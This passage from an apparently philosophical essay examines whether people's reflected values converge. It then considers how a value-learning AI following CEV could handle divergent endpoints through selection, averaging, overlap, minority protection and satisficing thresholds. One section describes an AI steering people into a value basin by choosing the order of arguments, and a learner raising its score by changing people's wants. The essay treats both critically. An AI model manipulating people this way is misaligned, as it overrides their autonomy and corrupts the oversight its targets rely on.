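Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people should find agreement at least as hard as the people in their model, because they simplified the model so that everyone reaches an equilibrium. But one of those simplifications probably makes agreement harder. People in the model can never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so early accidents are permanent. A real person could go back to the case of the human who can't feel pain, notice the other way to fix the rule, and decide that it was better. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognise a trade-off between letting people keep reopening questions, which might mean they never settle, and making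 them settle, which makes them less likely to settle in the same place.

### The order in which philosophers see cases

Herreshoff thought that the order in which people hear arguments might lead them to different values, and psychologists can test a small part of this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave people moral cases in different orders and found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected others. They then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*.

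The study included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The cases involved a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In Switch, someone saves the five by diverting the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. In Push, someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant judged Switch and one of the other two, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

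Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Among people who saw Push and Switch, 24% rated them equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. The ratings of philosophy professors who specialised in ethics were no more stable. Among those who saw Switch with either Push or Drop, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

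Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the cases as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that this reduced the effect of the order of the cases. Nor did the effect seem smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies confirmed that philosophers are subject to these effects.

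People may show this pattern because they want to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker (Push) may notice that diverting the boxcar (Switch) also kills one person to save five, and so judge it more harshly. Someone who approves of Switch first still finds Push hard to accept, and the order changed ratings of Push much less. Trying to be consistent can therefore preserve the effect of which case came first, as well as correct it.

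Ninety-eight seconds is longer than most people spend on a survey question, but it is far too little reflection to reach an endpoint. The participants also never saw how people in the other group had answered. If they had known that the order of the cases affected their answers, many would probably have rejected that influence, and might then have worked out a judgment that both groups could accept. The experiments varied the order of cases, so they didn't measure how much weight people give to an unwelcome argument, the factor that decided whether Fred came to care about fish.

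Accidents of order would matter more if they changed people's general principles, because people use those principles to judge later cases. The evidence on this is mixed. The doctrine of double effect says, in these cases, that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. In the follow-up, 59% endorsed it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first, which is no real difference. But the choice of cases did affect another principle. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal way, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

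### Four decades of values surveys

Surveys cover far more people and much longer periods. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. National values diverged over this period, most sharply on questions about tolerance and self-expression. Seven of these questions were about whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and how important it is for children to be obedient. People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas gave steadily more permissive answers, while answers elsewhere were stable.

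This is good evidence that modern life has not yet made the world's values more alike. It is much weaker evidence of different basins, because countries could move apart for a while even if they were all heading for the same place. If two people follow the earlier toy rule, in which $x$ changes to $x + 0.5\,(x - x^3)$, and start at 0.1 and 0.3, both end up at 1. But the one who starts at 0.3 moves faster at first, so the gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.48 in three rounds. By the eighth round it has shrunk to about 0.002. A survey that covered only the first three rounds would show divergence.

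Different circumstances explain some of the pattern. Countries with similar incomes per person held similar values throughout the forty years. But income can't explain all of it. Between 2000 and 2020, income rose by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada, but acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people placed on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. This counts against the hope that any culture would drift toward ours if it had our standard of living, although Hong Kong and Canada also differ in their laws, schools and religions, any of which might explain the difference.

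Nearby countries also became more alike, even as the world as a whole diverged. Neighbours share media, migrants and religious movements, so they may be influencing each other, as the two people in the earlier numerical model did. In that case, people in a region could come to agree on values they wouldn't have reached separately.

Even a complete account of the circumstances would not rule out different basins, because a circumstance such as growing up in Hong Kong instead of Canada could be what puts someone in one basin instead of another. We would need to know whether people from the two places would still differ if they had the same information and plenty of time to think about it, which the survey doesn't measure. The seven questions also cover only a small part of what people value. Countries that disagree about divorce might be moving closer on slavery or famine.

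### What discussion adds

Neither simulation lets people talk to each other, although Yudkowsky's proposal requires it. Freivogel leaves open whether discussion would produce more consensus or more polarisation. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who shared their rules and verdicts would reach a common equilibrium much faster. They point out that some institutions already encourage this. Judges try to follow earlier rulings, and a philosophy teacher may tell students which analysis of a puzzle most people accept.

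These practices can produce agreement on whichever answer came first. If the first court had ruled the other way, later courts might have agreed just as strongly on the opposite rule.

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material and moderated small-group discussions, then survey them again. The change between the two surveys measures how a short period of better information and discussion affects opinion, but on its own it doesn't separate learning from conformity. A group may become more uniform because its members corrected each other's mistakes, or because nobody wanted to argue with a confident speaker. If most members leaned the same way at the start, discussion may also push them further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarisation.

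Comparing many groups would help. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 people who disagree about eating animals into twenty groups of ten, and everyone gives their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. If the standard deviation of individual opinions is 20 points, then before any discussion the standard deviation of the group averages should be about

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 6.3.$$

If everyone finds the same reasons persuasive, the group averages should move closer together. If each group follows its own early speakers, people will agree more within their group, but the group averages will move further apart. A researcher who looked at only one group would see growing agreement in either case.

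The twenty groups could also reach the same answer because the briefing material was slanted toward it. To check for this, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with material written by different people, preferably including some who disagree about what counts as balanced.

### Telling one basin from several

No one can go through the same reflection twice, but researchers can randomly assign similar people to different versions of it, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did. To learn about endpoints, researchers would have to run such studies for months or years and measure participants' views repeatedly. Participants would also need to learn what others had concluded and why, so that they could correct their own mistakes.

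If reflection leads everyone to a single endpoint, people who start far apart should keep getting closer until they hardly differ. The order in which they hear arguments, the people they talk to and who wrote the briefing material might change how quickly they converge, but not where they end up. People who don't especially like simple theories should converge too. If only those who like simple theories do, they may agree only because they share that taste.

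If there are several basins, reflection would sort people into clusters. People within a cluster would keep growing more alike, but the differences between clusters would stop shrinking. Members of different clusters would accept the same facts and could state each other's best arguments accurately. If a moving speech or a new friend drew someone away for a time, they would tend to drift back. People's starting views should also predict well which cluster they join. If very similar people joined different clusters because they heard the arguments in a different order, that would suggest path dependence instead.

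A gap that stops shrinking isn't enough to show that there are several basins, because both people may still be moving toward the same endpoint. In the example with starting points of 0.1 and 0.3, the gap barely changes between the third and fourth rounds, from 0.476 to 0.472, while the slower person moves from 0.33 to 0.47 and is still on the way to 1. Researchers would have to check that both people have stopped changing their minds, then disturb their views a little and see whether those views return to where they were.

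Showing that reflection has several endpoints would be easier than showing that it has only one. If a few well-informed people settled on opposite views about embryos and returned to them after every challenge, that would be strong evidence that at least some human reflection ends in different places. Agreement about embryos would show only that people converge on that question. They might still disagree about what to do with a galaxy, so researchers would have to ask them about that too.

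## What follows for a value learner if people already diverge

Suppose Bob and Sally do have different endpoints on abortion, and a very capable AI has worked out both of them without error. The AI still needs something to aim at, and knowing where Bob and Sally would end up doesn't tell it whose endpoint to serve. We can set out the problem as an argument:

1. What the AI should aim at depends on the endpoints of the people alive today.
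2. Those endpoints differ.
3. To get a single target, designers therefore need a rule for choosing one endpoint or combining several.
4. Any such rule favours some people by standards that others would reject even after full reflection.

If people are already heading toward different values, designers would have to either give the AI a single target, and so impose on some people something they would never come to accept, or do without a single target.

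### How well the premises hold up

A moral realist would deny that the target depends on anyone's endpoint. But the designers would still have to find out what is right, and their best evidence would probably be the conclusions of people who had reflected well. If those conclusions conflicted, the designers would need a way to decide which to believe.

*Position* (2026) proposes an alternative to CEV that fixes only part of the AI's target in advance. It would give the AI a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because people need these for almost any goal, and would let people differ about everything above the floor. An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that extrapolated humanity approved of a well-meant deception, but an AI with this floor would not. The floor doesn't settle what to do about abortion, since an honest and competent doctor might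 perform one or refuse. It also overrides the views of anyone who would approve of the deception after full reflection.

The evidence doesn't show that people's endpoints differ on familiar questions. But the argument holds if there is even one lasting difference that affects what the AI should do, and it would be surprising if there were none among eight billion people.

Different endpoints don't always force a choice. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want an apple. They may well fight if there is only one apple, but they have no reason to if there are two. Sarma concludes that an aligned AI has to find outcomes that satisfy everyone within the available resources, which doesn't require people to agree. Enough wealth might end many disputes, but not the one between Bob and Sally,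 because Bob objects to what happens in Sally's hospital and would still object if he had his own. So the designers need a rule only when people's endpoints conflict over something they can't divide.

*Personal Universes* (2019) says that merging people's moral preferences is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests. That supports the last premise, but "any such rule" is too strong, because people who disagree about an answer can accept the same way of reaching it. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, if Carol doesn't expect Alice's endpoint to be closer to her own than Bob's is, Alice can't easily persuade her that the AI should follow Alice's instead of Bob's.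 Extrapolating everyone is then the obvious arrangement for all of them to settle on.

This is a good reason to accept the arrangement in advance, but unlike the scientists, Bob and Sally can't expect the evidence to show that one of them was right. Bob might agree to the procedure today and later find that it permits what he regards as killing. Whether he would still accept it depends on how much he values keeping agreements, which is also part of his endpoint. So there may be no rule that everyone would accept after reflection.

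### Why more data does not settle it

Evidence can show an AI what Sally wants, but it can't make her want the same as Bob. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the *epistemic* problem of finding out what people want from the *normative* problem of deciding what the target should be. (It adds a *dynamic* problem, which is that the target may change over time.)

Suppose everyone's endpoint is either 1 or −1, as in the culture-and-freedom model, and each observation of a person points to their real endpoint 80% of the time. The AI starts with even odds on Sally's endpoint. Each observation that points to 1 multiplies the odds in favor of 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so five in a row raise them to 1,024 to 1 and remove almost all of the AI's uncertainty.

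Now suppose that 60 people in a hundred are heading for 1 and 40 for −1, but the AI assumes that they all share an endpoint. If it observes each person once, about 56 observations will point to 1 and 44 to −1, which gives odds of

$$4^{\,56-44} = 4^{12} \approx 17 \text{ million to } 1$$

that everyone's endpoint is 1. The AI treats the other 44 observations as noise. With a thousand people, the odds rise to about $10^{72}$ to 1. More data makes the AI more certain, but 40% of the people still want something else.

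A learner that allowed for several endpoints could find them by observing each person many times. Observations of Sally would mostly point to 1 and observations of Bob mostly to −1, which would be very unlikely if they shared an endpoint. The learner would also have to extrapolate, because a person can repeat the same mistake every time. But once it knows that people are split 60 to 40, and who is on which side, it can't learn from more data what to do about the split.

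Current training data often can't show whether people hold different values or some of them made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of posts that three people each labeled as hate speech, offensive, or neither. Suppose everyone would call a post offensive if they read it carefully, but each reader has a 20% chance of misreading it. The chance that three readers split two to one is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 48%. If nobody misreads the post but 20% of people draw the line elsewhere, the chance is also 48%. The paper says it can't distinguish these cases. It suggests that averaging such labels presents a value judgment as a fact and makes models overconfident about the posts that divide people, though it tested this on only one boundary in one dataset.

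Companies commonly train chatbots by having people compare pairs of answers and fitting a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) explains that the standard method fits one reward model to everyone's pooled judgments, although people may disagree because their values differ as well as because they make mistakes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning a set of reward models instead. If 40% of people prefer one answer to another, about 40% of the models should score it higher. This preserves the disagreement, but each model would produce a different chatbot, so someone must still choose which chatbot to use when a decision affects everybody.

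Uncertainty about human values can also make an AI safer. Stuart Russell's principles for AI design, which Sarma cites, require a machine to start out uncertain about those values and learn them from people's choices. That uncertainty gives the machine good reason to ask before it acts. Disagreement between people doesn't provide the same safeguard, because a machine that already knew what Bob and Sally each wanted would not need to ask them.

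### Choosing one endpoint

Designers could choose whose endpoint counts. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a LessWrong post, argues for extrapolating a subset of people instead of all humankind. A small group with similar values would agree about more, so an AI could do more for them. In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter wanted to extrapolate only the team that builds the AI, and expected the team's wishes to include respect for everyone else. A critic replied that if the team's endpoint resembled humanity's, restricting the extrapolation would make nobody safer. If the restriction does make the team safer, other people must be heading toward a different endpoint, and they have as much reason to fear the team's endpoint as the team has to fear theirs.

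They would also have a reason to try to finish first. Suppose two teams are equally likely to finish first, and one could raise its chance to 70% by skipping safety tests, at a 10% risk of killing everyone. If the winner gets everything it wants (worth 1) and the loser gets nothing, skipping the tests raises that team's expected result from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If either team would extrapolate everybody's values, and each expects 0.8 from that, skipping the tests lowers its expected result from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

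Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people this motive. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda members who were building a powerful AI and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to extrapolate the values of only Americans or only Muslims, but each could advise the other to include the whole world. The argument works on people who think they might be mistaken. Someone who was certain of his values, and would still be certain after reflection, would have less reason to agree unless he expected the other side to build the AI first.

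### Averaging

In the culture-and-freedom model, averaging the endpoints 1 and −1 gives 0, which is unstable. Someone who cared only about freedom would reject it, and so would someone who cared only about preserving cultures. Similarly, in Arbital's example, one scientist thinks the electron's mass is $9.1 \times 10^{-28}$ grams, another thinks it is $9.1 \times 10^{-34}$ grams, and neither would be happy with $9.1 \times 10^{-31}$ grams.

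An AI could instead average how highly people rate each possible future, then choose the future with the best average. This sounds like a compromise, but it may not produce one. Take the earlier example in which Sally's values favour music and Bob's favour sport, and suppose 60% of people are like Sally and 40% like Bob. If a share $s$ of the world's resources goes to music, the average rating is

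$$0.6\,(0.9 + 0.1s) + 0.4\,(1 - 0.1s) = 0.94 + 0.02s.$$

This is highest when $s = 1$, so the majority gets all music and the minority gets no sport. If we doubled the ratings of Bob's group because we decided that they felt everything twice as strongly, the best future would be all sport. The result depends on how the designers compare different people's ratings, and people with different endpoints might never agree on that.

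Averaging does no great harm here because neither side much minds the other's ideal future, but it would do great harm if each side thought the other's ideal future was worthless. Some middle positions are also acceptable in themselves. Bob and Sally might both tolerate a law that permits early abortions and forbids late ones, though neither thinks it is right. Averaging doesn't guarantee this kind of acceptance, so the AI would have to check for it separately.

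### Steering people into one basin

An AI could also get a single target by changing people until they agreed. If it knew who was close to the boundary in the toy model, it could show each of them the arguments in whatever order led them to −1, without lying. Everyone it steered would sincerely approve of the result, and a later extrapolation would show much less disagreement.

Their approval wouldn't justify what the AI had done, because they would have approved just as sincerely if it had steered them to 1. Some influence is unavoidable, since people have to hear arguments in some order. It becomes manipulation when the AI chooses the order to reach a particular endpoint rather than to help people judge the arguments. Designers could let people choose the order or randomize it, but then the endpoint of anyone near the boundary might depend on luck.

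Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call it paternalism when an AI with hidden moral assumptions pushes users toward a narrow set of values, even if someone justifies this as benevolent. They contrast it with guidance that people have authorised, such as help they requested in living up to their own long-term goals. Sally would find it hard to authorise an order of arguments, because informed consent requires knowing where each order leads, and learning this might change where she ends up.

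An AI could steer people without anyone planning it. If designers score a value learner by how well its target matches people's wishes, the learner can raise its score by learning more about people or by changing what they want. People could also steer each other. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of extrapolated humanity is selfish, and he accepts that this group might vote to ensure the other 20% grew up selfish too.

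### Acting only where people agree

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. If Bob and Sally disagree about abortion but both want to stop an asteroid, the AI stops the asteroid. It doesn't have to choose between their values, average them or change anyone's mind.

This answer doesn't require people to agree on their reasons for supporting an action. Bob might want to stop an asteroid strike because he thinks every human life is sacred, and Sally because she wants to prevent pain. Yudkowsky hopes that an extrapolation could at least identify "emergency first aid" for humanity, and guesses that people's wishes are more likely to converge when the need is more obvious.

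A common worry is that the AI would find no agreement and report that there is no solution. One LessWrong commenter claims that no value would be universal, however intelligent and well informed people became, because a psychopath would still want different things. Taken literally, this is hard to deny, since even if only one person in a million rejected a proposal at their endpoint, eight billion people would include 8,000 objectors.

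If overlap requires everyone to agree, it may well be empty, so designers have to settle for nearly everyone and decide how many that is. Another commenter points out that any threshold could go wrong. If the AI needs too much agreement, a few people who believe that death is good for us could stop it from curing old age. If it needs too little, the agreement of 99% of people could be enough for it to kill the other 1%. The same threshold could fail both ways on different questions. Choosing a threshold also means choosing a rule for combining people's endpoints, and acting on the overlap was supposed to make such a rule unnecessary.

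Arbital answers the "no solution" worry by considering what it means to help someone. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you bring one they both like. If there isn't one, you look for a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and perhaps toss a coin to decide who gets their way. You can also help someone with inconsistent wishes fairly easily. A person might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, but you could still let them choose and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. If a procedure finds that starving people have no coherent wish for food, its designers should suspect that the procedure is flawed.

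This is convincing about food and poison but less so about abortion, where neither side would accept a coin toss as easily as someone waiting for juice would. It also lets designers reject a procedure because of its result, and a designer who keeps doing that is choosing the result. Yudkowsky saw this danger and suggested a limit of three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Arbital adds that if a team made a dozen attempts, the one it accepted would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

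Any overlap may be too small to be of much use. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes a roughly comparable experiment, with five ways to train language models on ratings from people who sometimes disagreed.

| How the training treated disagreement | Change in toxicity |
| --- | --- |
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
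| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Picked a rating at random | −0.146 |
| Required full consensus | −0.039 |

Requiring consensus produced only about a sixth as much improvement as keeping every rating. This may be partly because it left less data to learn from. The comparison also rests on the assumption that less toxicity is better, so it shows how much a consensus rule limits progress toward a measurable goal, but not which goal an AI should have when people disagree about that.

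### An unpopular minority

Wei Dai asked what CEV would do if people couldn't agree on whether to protect, persecute or ignore an unpopular minority. Suppose 80% of people would still want to attack the other 20% after full reflection. An AI that acts only on values everyone shares won't join the attack, because the minority objects, and it won't prevent the attack, because the majority objects to that.

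One commenter replied that something other than the AI might protect the minority, as police, courts and sympathetic neighbours already do. But courts and police depend on public support, and a determined majority of 80% could eventually take them over. Protection might also be a side effect of something everyone wants. For example, an AI that kept everyone safe from terrible weapons would make massacres harder.

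The majority might have its own reasons to want protection for minorities. If 99% of people could repeatedly agree to kill the least popular 1%, the population would halve after 69 rounds, and most people can't be sure they would stay popular that long. Anyone who thought this through would see the value of a rule against this killing. The argument is weaker for a majority that feels permanently secure, and it doesn't protect those who never had a say.

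Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people fell into what he calls the "niceness attractor" when the AI extrapolated their values. The other 80% wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might allow anyone with a computer to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. The voters would lose nothing, and the AI wouldn't extrapolate the victims' wishes because the victims don't exist yet. The majority might also vote to leave the kinder 20% out of any future extrapolation.

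Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the initial design. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten, and he thought that deciding the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. His safeguard was a *Last Judge*, a person who could look at the predicted result and answer yes or no before the AI acted. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would add its own bill of rights.

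One argument against Yudkowsky is that anyone confident that extrapolation would protect minorities should be about equally willing to write that protection in now. If they hesitate, they may be less confident than they say. He could answer that he trusts the general idea but not his own wording. That is reasonable for a complicated right, but much less so for a rule against killing people for being unpopular.

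He also wrote that 80% agreement might be enough for the AI to start writing its own successor. The cruel majority he worries about in the niceness example is also 80% of humanity, so an AI using that threshold would serve it as readily as it would a kind majority.

Doing nothing is often less neutral than it looks. It is a middle option between helping the majority and protecting the minority, but its consequences often don't fall in the middle, because they depend on which group is stronger.

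| What the AI does | If the majority is much stronger | If the two sides are evenly matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protects the minority | The minority is safe | The minority is safe |
| Nothing | The majority attacks and wins | Each side may deter the other |
| Helps the majority | The majority attacks and wins | The majority attacks and wins |

The AI's earlier actions may also have determined which group is stronger. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI should provide cheap energy and better machines, and the majority then uses them to build weapons. The AI would have done only what everyone agreed on at every step, but the minority would be in more danger than if nobody had built the AI.

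Inaction can still be the right policy. One critic of CEV observed that dictators die and ruling classes lose power, but a very powerful AI could impose its decisions forever. If people settle a dispute badly on their own, they may be able to settle it better later, so an AI that can't tell which side is right has good reason to stay out of many arguments. Staying out doesn't help a minority that is about to be killed, because its members will be dead before the majority changes its mind.

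### Whether a single target was needed at all

Some researchers would say that the dilemma comes from looking for a single target. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support human flourishing, but they don't define one ideal life for everyone to converge on. They call stable patterns in an AI's behaviour "attractors" and expect several good ones for different people and settings. Users and communities would decide what their systems should aim at, and many institutions would share oversight.

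Other papers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover, and points out that groups with very different moralities can live together without resolving their differences. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a variety of values keeps intelligent systems adaptable in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to remove it. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), pluralism is about how people who disagree treat each other. The paper argues that an AI should keep their disagreement visible and revise its own position only for good reasons, not to please whoever it is talking to.

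This objection succeeds for many uses of AI. Sally and Bob can each have an assistant that helps them live by their own values, and nobody has to combine the two sets of values. The dilemma is most serious for the kind of system Yudkowsky had in mind, which is powerful enough to settle questions for everyone. If nobody builds such a system, most of those questions may not need a single answer.

But Sally and Bob will sometimes want their assistants to do incompatible things. Laukkonen and colleagues require AI systems to be "safe and cooperative" as well as helpful, and people have to share some idea of what that means. If Sally asks her assistant to book an abortion and it does, she thinks it has been safe and cooperative, but Bob thinks it has helped to kill someone. Letting users decide what their assistants do favours Sally here, because she has an assistant and the fetus doesn't, while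 any rule against the booking would favour Bob. Rules for living together cover much less than a complete set of values, so people with different endpoints are more likely to agree on them, but Bob and Sally still need to agree on a rule for the hospital.

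## Keeping open a future that each group could accept

Bob and Sally may never agree on the best rule for the hospital, but there might be a rule that each could live with. In August 2008, Yudkowsky suggested something similar for cases where an extrapolation has several attractors. He wrote that the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". To *satisfice* is to choose an option that is good enough by a stated threshold, rather than the best option by one measure.

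He made the remark while denying that he had ever promised a single outcome, and he was writing about one extrapolated human. The remark doesn't cover what to do when several people are each heading for a different attractor, or who decides what is good enough.

That month, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), he accepted that the order in which people hear arguments might send them into distinct attractors. His main idea for handling this was to have the AI search through all the orders, overlay the results and see how far they cohered, instead of looking for one best path. A commenter asked which influences the AI would include, whether hitting someone with an iron rod counted as an argument, and whether being dead and slowly decaying was coherent. The last question is fair, because everyone ends up that way if left alone, so results can agree for reasons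 unrelated to values.

Another commenter there asked about people who want incompatible things, such as two countries of about 60 million people that each want above all to defeat the other, or a billion people who each want an Olympic gold medal. These are present wishes, which reflection might change. A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* came closer to the harder case by describing two people who stay committed to different moral standards even when fully rational and informed. One wants to satisfy people's preferences, and the other wants everyone to follow rules that any rational agent could will. The commenter asked whether either standard could count as better, but didn't ask what an AI should do for the two of them.

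### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they can't examine every option. Someone selling a house, for example, doesn't know what offers will come, so they can set a price that would satisfy them and take the first offer that meets it. They can raise that price if good offers come easily and lower it if they don't.

This may just be a sensible way to maximize when searching costs something. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anything from \$100,000 to \$200,000, and each week's wait costs the seller \$2,000. Let $r$ be the lowest price the seller will accept, in thousands of dollars. At the best $r$, the expected gain from waiting for one more offer equals the cost of waiting:

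$$\frac{(200 - r)^2}{200} = 2,$$

which gives $r = 180$. A seller who takes the first offer of at least \$180,000 looks like a satisficer, but no other policy would do better on average. If waiting cost \$500 a week, the best threshold would be \$190,000. If it cost nothing, the seller should hold out for nearly \$200,000.

Philosophers disagree about whether satisficing is ever rational for any other reason. In the 1980s, Michael Slote argued that it is. He imagined a fairy-tale hero who can wish for anything but asks only for enough money for his family to live comfortably. The hero would give up nothing by asking for more, yet his choice seems reasonable. Philip Pettit objected that someone who believes another option is better has no reason to choose the worse one. A defender of Pettit could add that the hero probably thinks great wealth would bring trouble, and so asked for what he thinks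 is best.

A very capable AI could compare futures easily, so the effort of searching gives it little reason to settle for one that is good enough. Disagreement within a group may give it a reason. In a 1955 paper, Simon considered options with several ratings that can't be reduced to one number, such as when a group's members prefer different things. Each member's rating can then have its own threshold for what is acceptable. Pettit's objection has less force here, because the members may not agree on which option is better.

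*Robust satisficing* is a related rule for people who can't put probabilities on what will happen. They look for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of possible futures, rather than the one that does best in the future they expect. A water authority, for example, might choose reservoirs that would serve its city tolerably whether the century is wet or dry. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad asked whether the rule implicitly depends on the probabilities it is meant to do without, and whether planners who care about robustness should optimize anyway.

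Their first question also comes up for an AI that doesn't know which endpoint Fred will reach. How robust a plan seems can depend on how the endpoints are counted. Suppose a plan is acceptable at nine of his ten possible endpoints. If those nine hardly differ, someone else could count them as one, and the plan would then be acceptable at only one of two.

### Three groups and three futures

Suppose people fall into three equal groups with different endpoints, and an AI could bring about any of three futures. Each group rates each future from 0 to 100.

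| Future | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total | Lowest rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 100 | 10 | 40 | 150 | 10 |
| Q | 15 | 100 | 95 | 210 | 15 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 62 | 197 | 62 |

An AI that maximized the total would choose Q, which is nearly ideal for B and C but terrible for A. If every group had to rate the future at least 60, the AI would choose R, although R is nobody's favourite. R is the only future that passes at any threshold above 15 and up to 62. No future passes at 63, because C rates R at 62.

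The AI could instead choose the future whose lowest rating from any group is highest. This rule also picks R, and it always gives an answer. But if the futures' lowest ratings were 1, 2 and 3, it would pick the one with a 3 without alerting the designers that every future was intolerable to some group. A threshold would alert them, because no future would meet it.

Choosing R over Q lowers the total by 13 points, but as with music and sport, the total depends on how the designers compare different groups' ratings. Doubling A's ratings gives R the highest total, at 267, and tripling them gives P the highest, at 350.

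Thresholds avoid this problem if each group sets its own. Doubling A's ratings doubles its threshold too, so A still accepts P and R and rejects Q. A common threshold of 60 still has the problem, because 60 may not mean the same to every group.

One LessWrong commenter wrote that CEV is supposed to aim for the optimal future, not a satisficing one, and guessed that each individual has only one optimal future. Even if that is true, A's best future is P and B's is Q, so telling an AI to aim for the optimal future doesn't settle which one it should choose. The AI can still improve on R when every group benefits. If it found a future that the groups rated 75, 70 and 66, it should choose that one, and no group would have reason to complain.

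The table could also describe one person, Fred, who might end up at endpoint A, B or C. If he had only a 2% chance of ending up at A, he could reasonably gamble on Q, because he would very probably love it. But if A were 2% of the population, choosing Q would certainly give those people a future they rate at 15. Yudkowsky's remark was about one person, and ignoring an unusual endpoint is much harder to justify when the remark is applied to groups.

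### Two meanings of "open"

Holding satisficing avenues open could mean either of two things. On a weak reading, each group still has some acceptable future within reach. On a strong reading, a single future that every group accepts is within reach. Let $F$ be the set of futures still within reach, $u_g(f)$ the rating that group $g$ gives future $f$, and $t_g$ that group's threshold. The two conditions are:

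- Weak: for every group $g$, there is a future $f$ in $F$ with $u_g(f) \ge t_g$.
- Strong: there is a future $f$ in $F$ such that $u_g(f) \ge t_g$ for every group $g$.

Suppose every threshold is 60, and the AI rules out R but keeps P and Q. A can still hope for P, and B and C can still hope for Q, so the weak condition holds. But each of the remaining futures is unacceptable to at least one group, and the AI has left the choice between them for someone to make later.

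Postponing the choice is useful if people are still reflecting, since A might come to like Q, or somebody might think of a fourth future. If all three groups have reached their endpoints, their ratings won't change, so postponing could help only if somebody thinks of a fourth future.

An AI could even lose R by trying to keep the best options open. Suppose its first step will leave either P and Q, or Q and R. If it judges each step by the best future each group could still get, leaving P and Q looks better, because A and B could each still get 100 and C could get 95. Leaving Q and R would limit A to 70. But the groups can't all have their best futures at once, and leaving P and Q rules out R, the only one of the three futures that all of them accept.

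Keeping R available also doesn't ensure that anyone will choose it. If the groups vote, B and C will choose Q. The AI could prevent this by removing Q as an option, but then it would be deciding against the favourite of two of the three groups. So the two parts of Yudkowsky's remark, keeping acceptable options open and not deciding, can conflict.

One compromise is to let people choose, and have the AI block only steps that would leave no future acceptable to everyone. This fits Yudkowsky's view in 2004 that blocking an action should take less agreement than approving one. The compromise isn't neutral, because A gains 55 points while B loses 35 and C loses 33, but each group gets at least what it said was enough.

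### Who sets the thresholds

If groups report their own thresholds, they have a reason to exaggerate. C could claim to need 80, which would rule out R and leave Q as the only future it accepts. Suppose the groups will get a future worth 30 to C if they can't agree, and let $p$ be the chance that A gives in and accepts Q. Exaggerating pays if

$$95p + 30(1 - p) > 62,$$

which is true when $p$ is above about 49%. If C expects A to stand firm, it does better to tell the truth.

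An AI that could extrapolate C's wishes would not have to take C's word for its threshold. But it would have to work out the real threshold, and there might not be a definite one. Simon noticed that people raise their demands when good options seem easy to find, so C might be content with 62 until it heard about Q.

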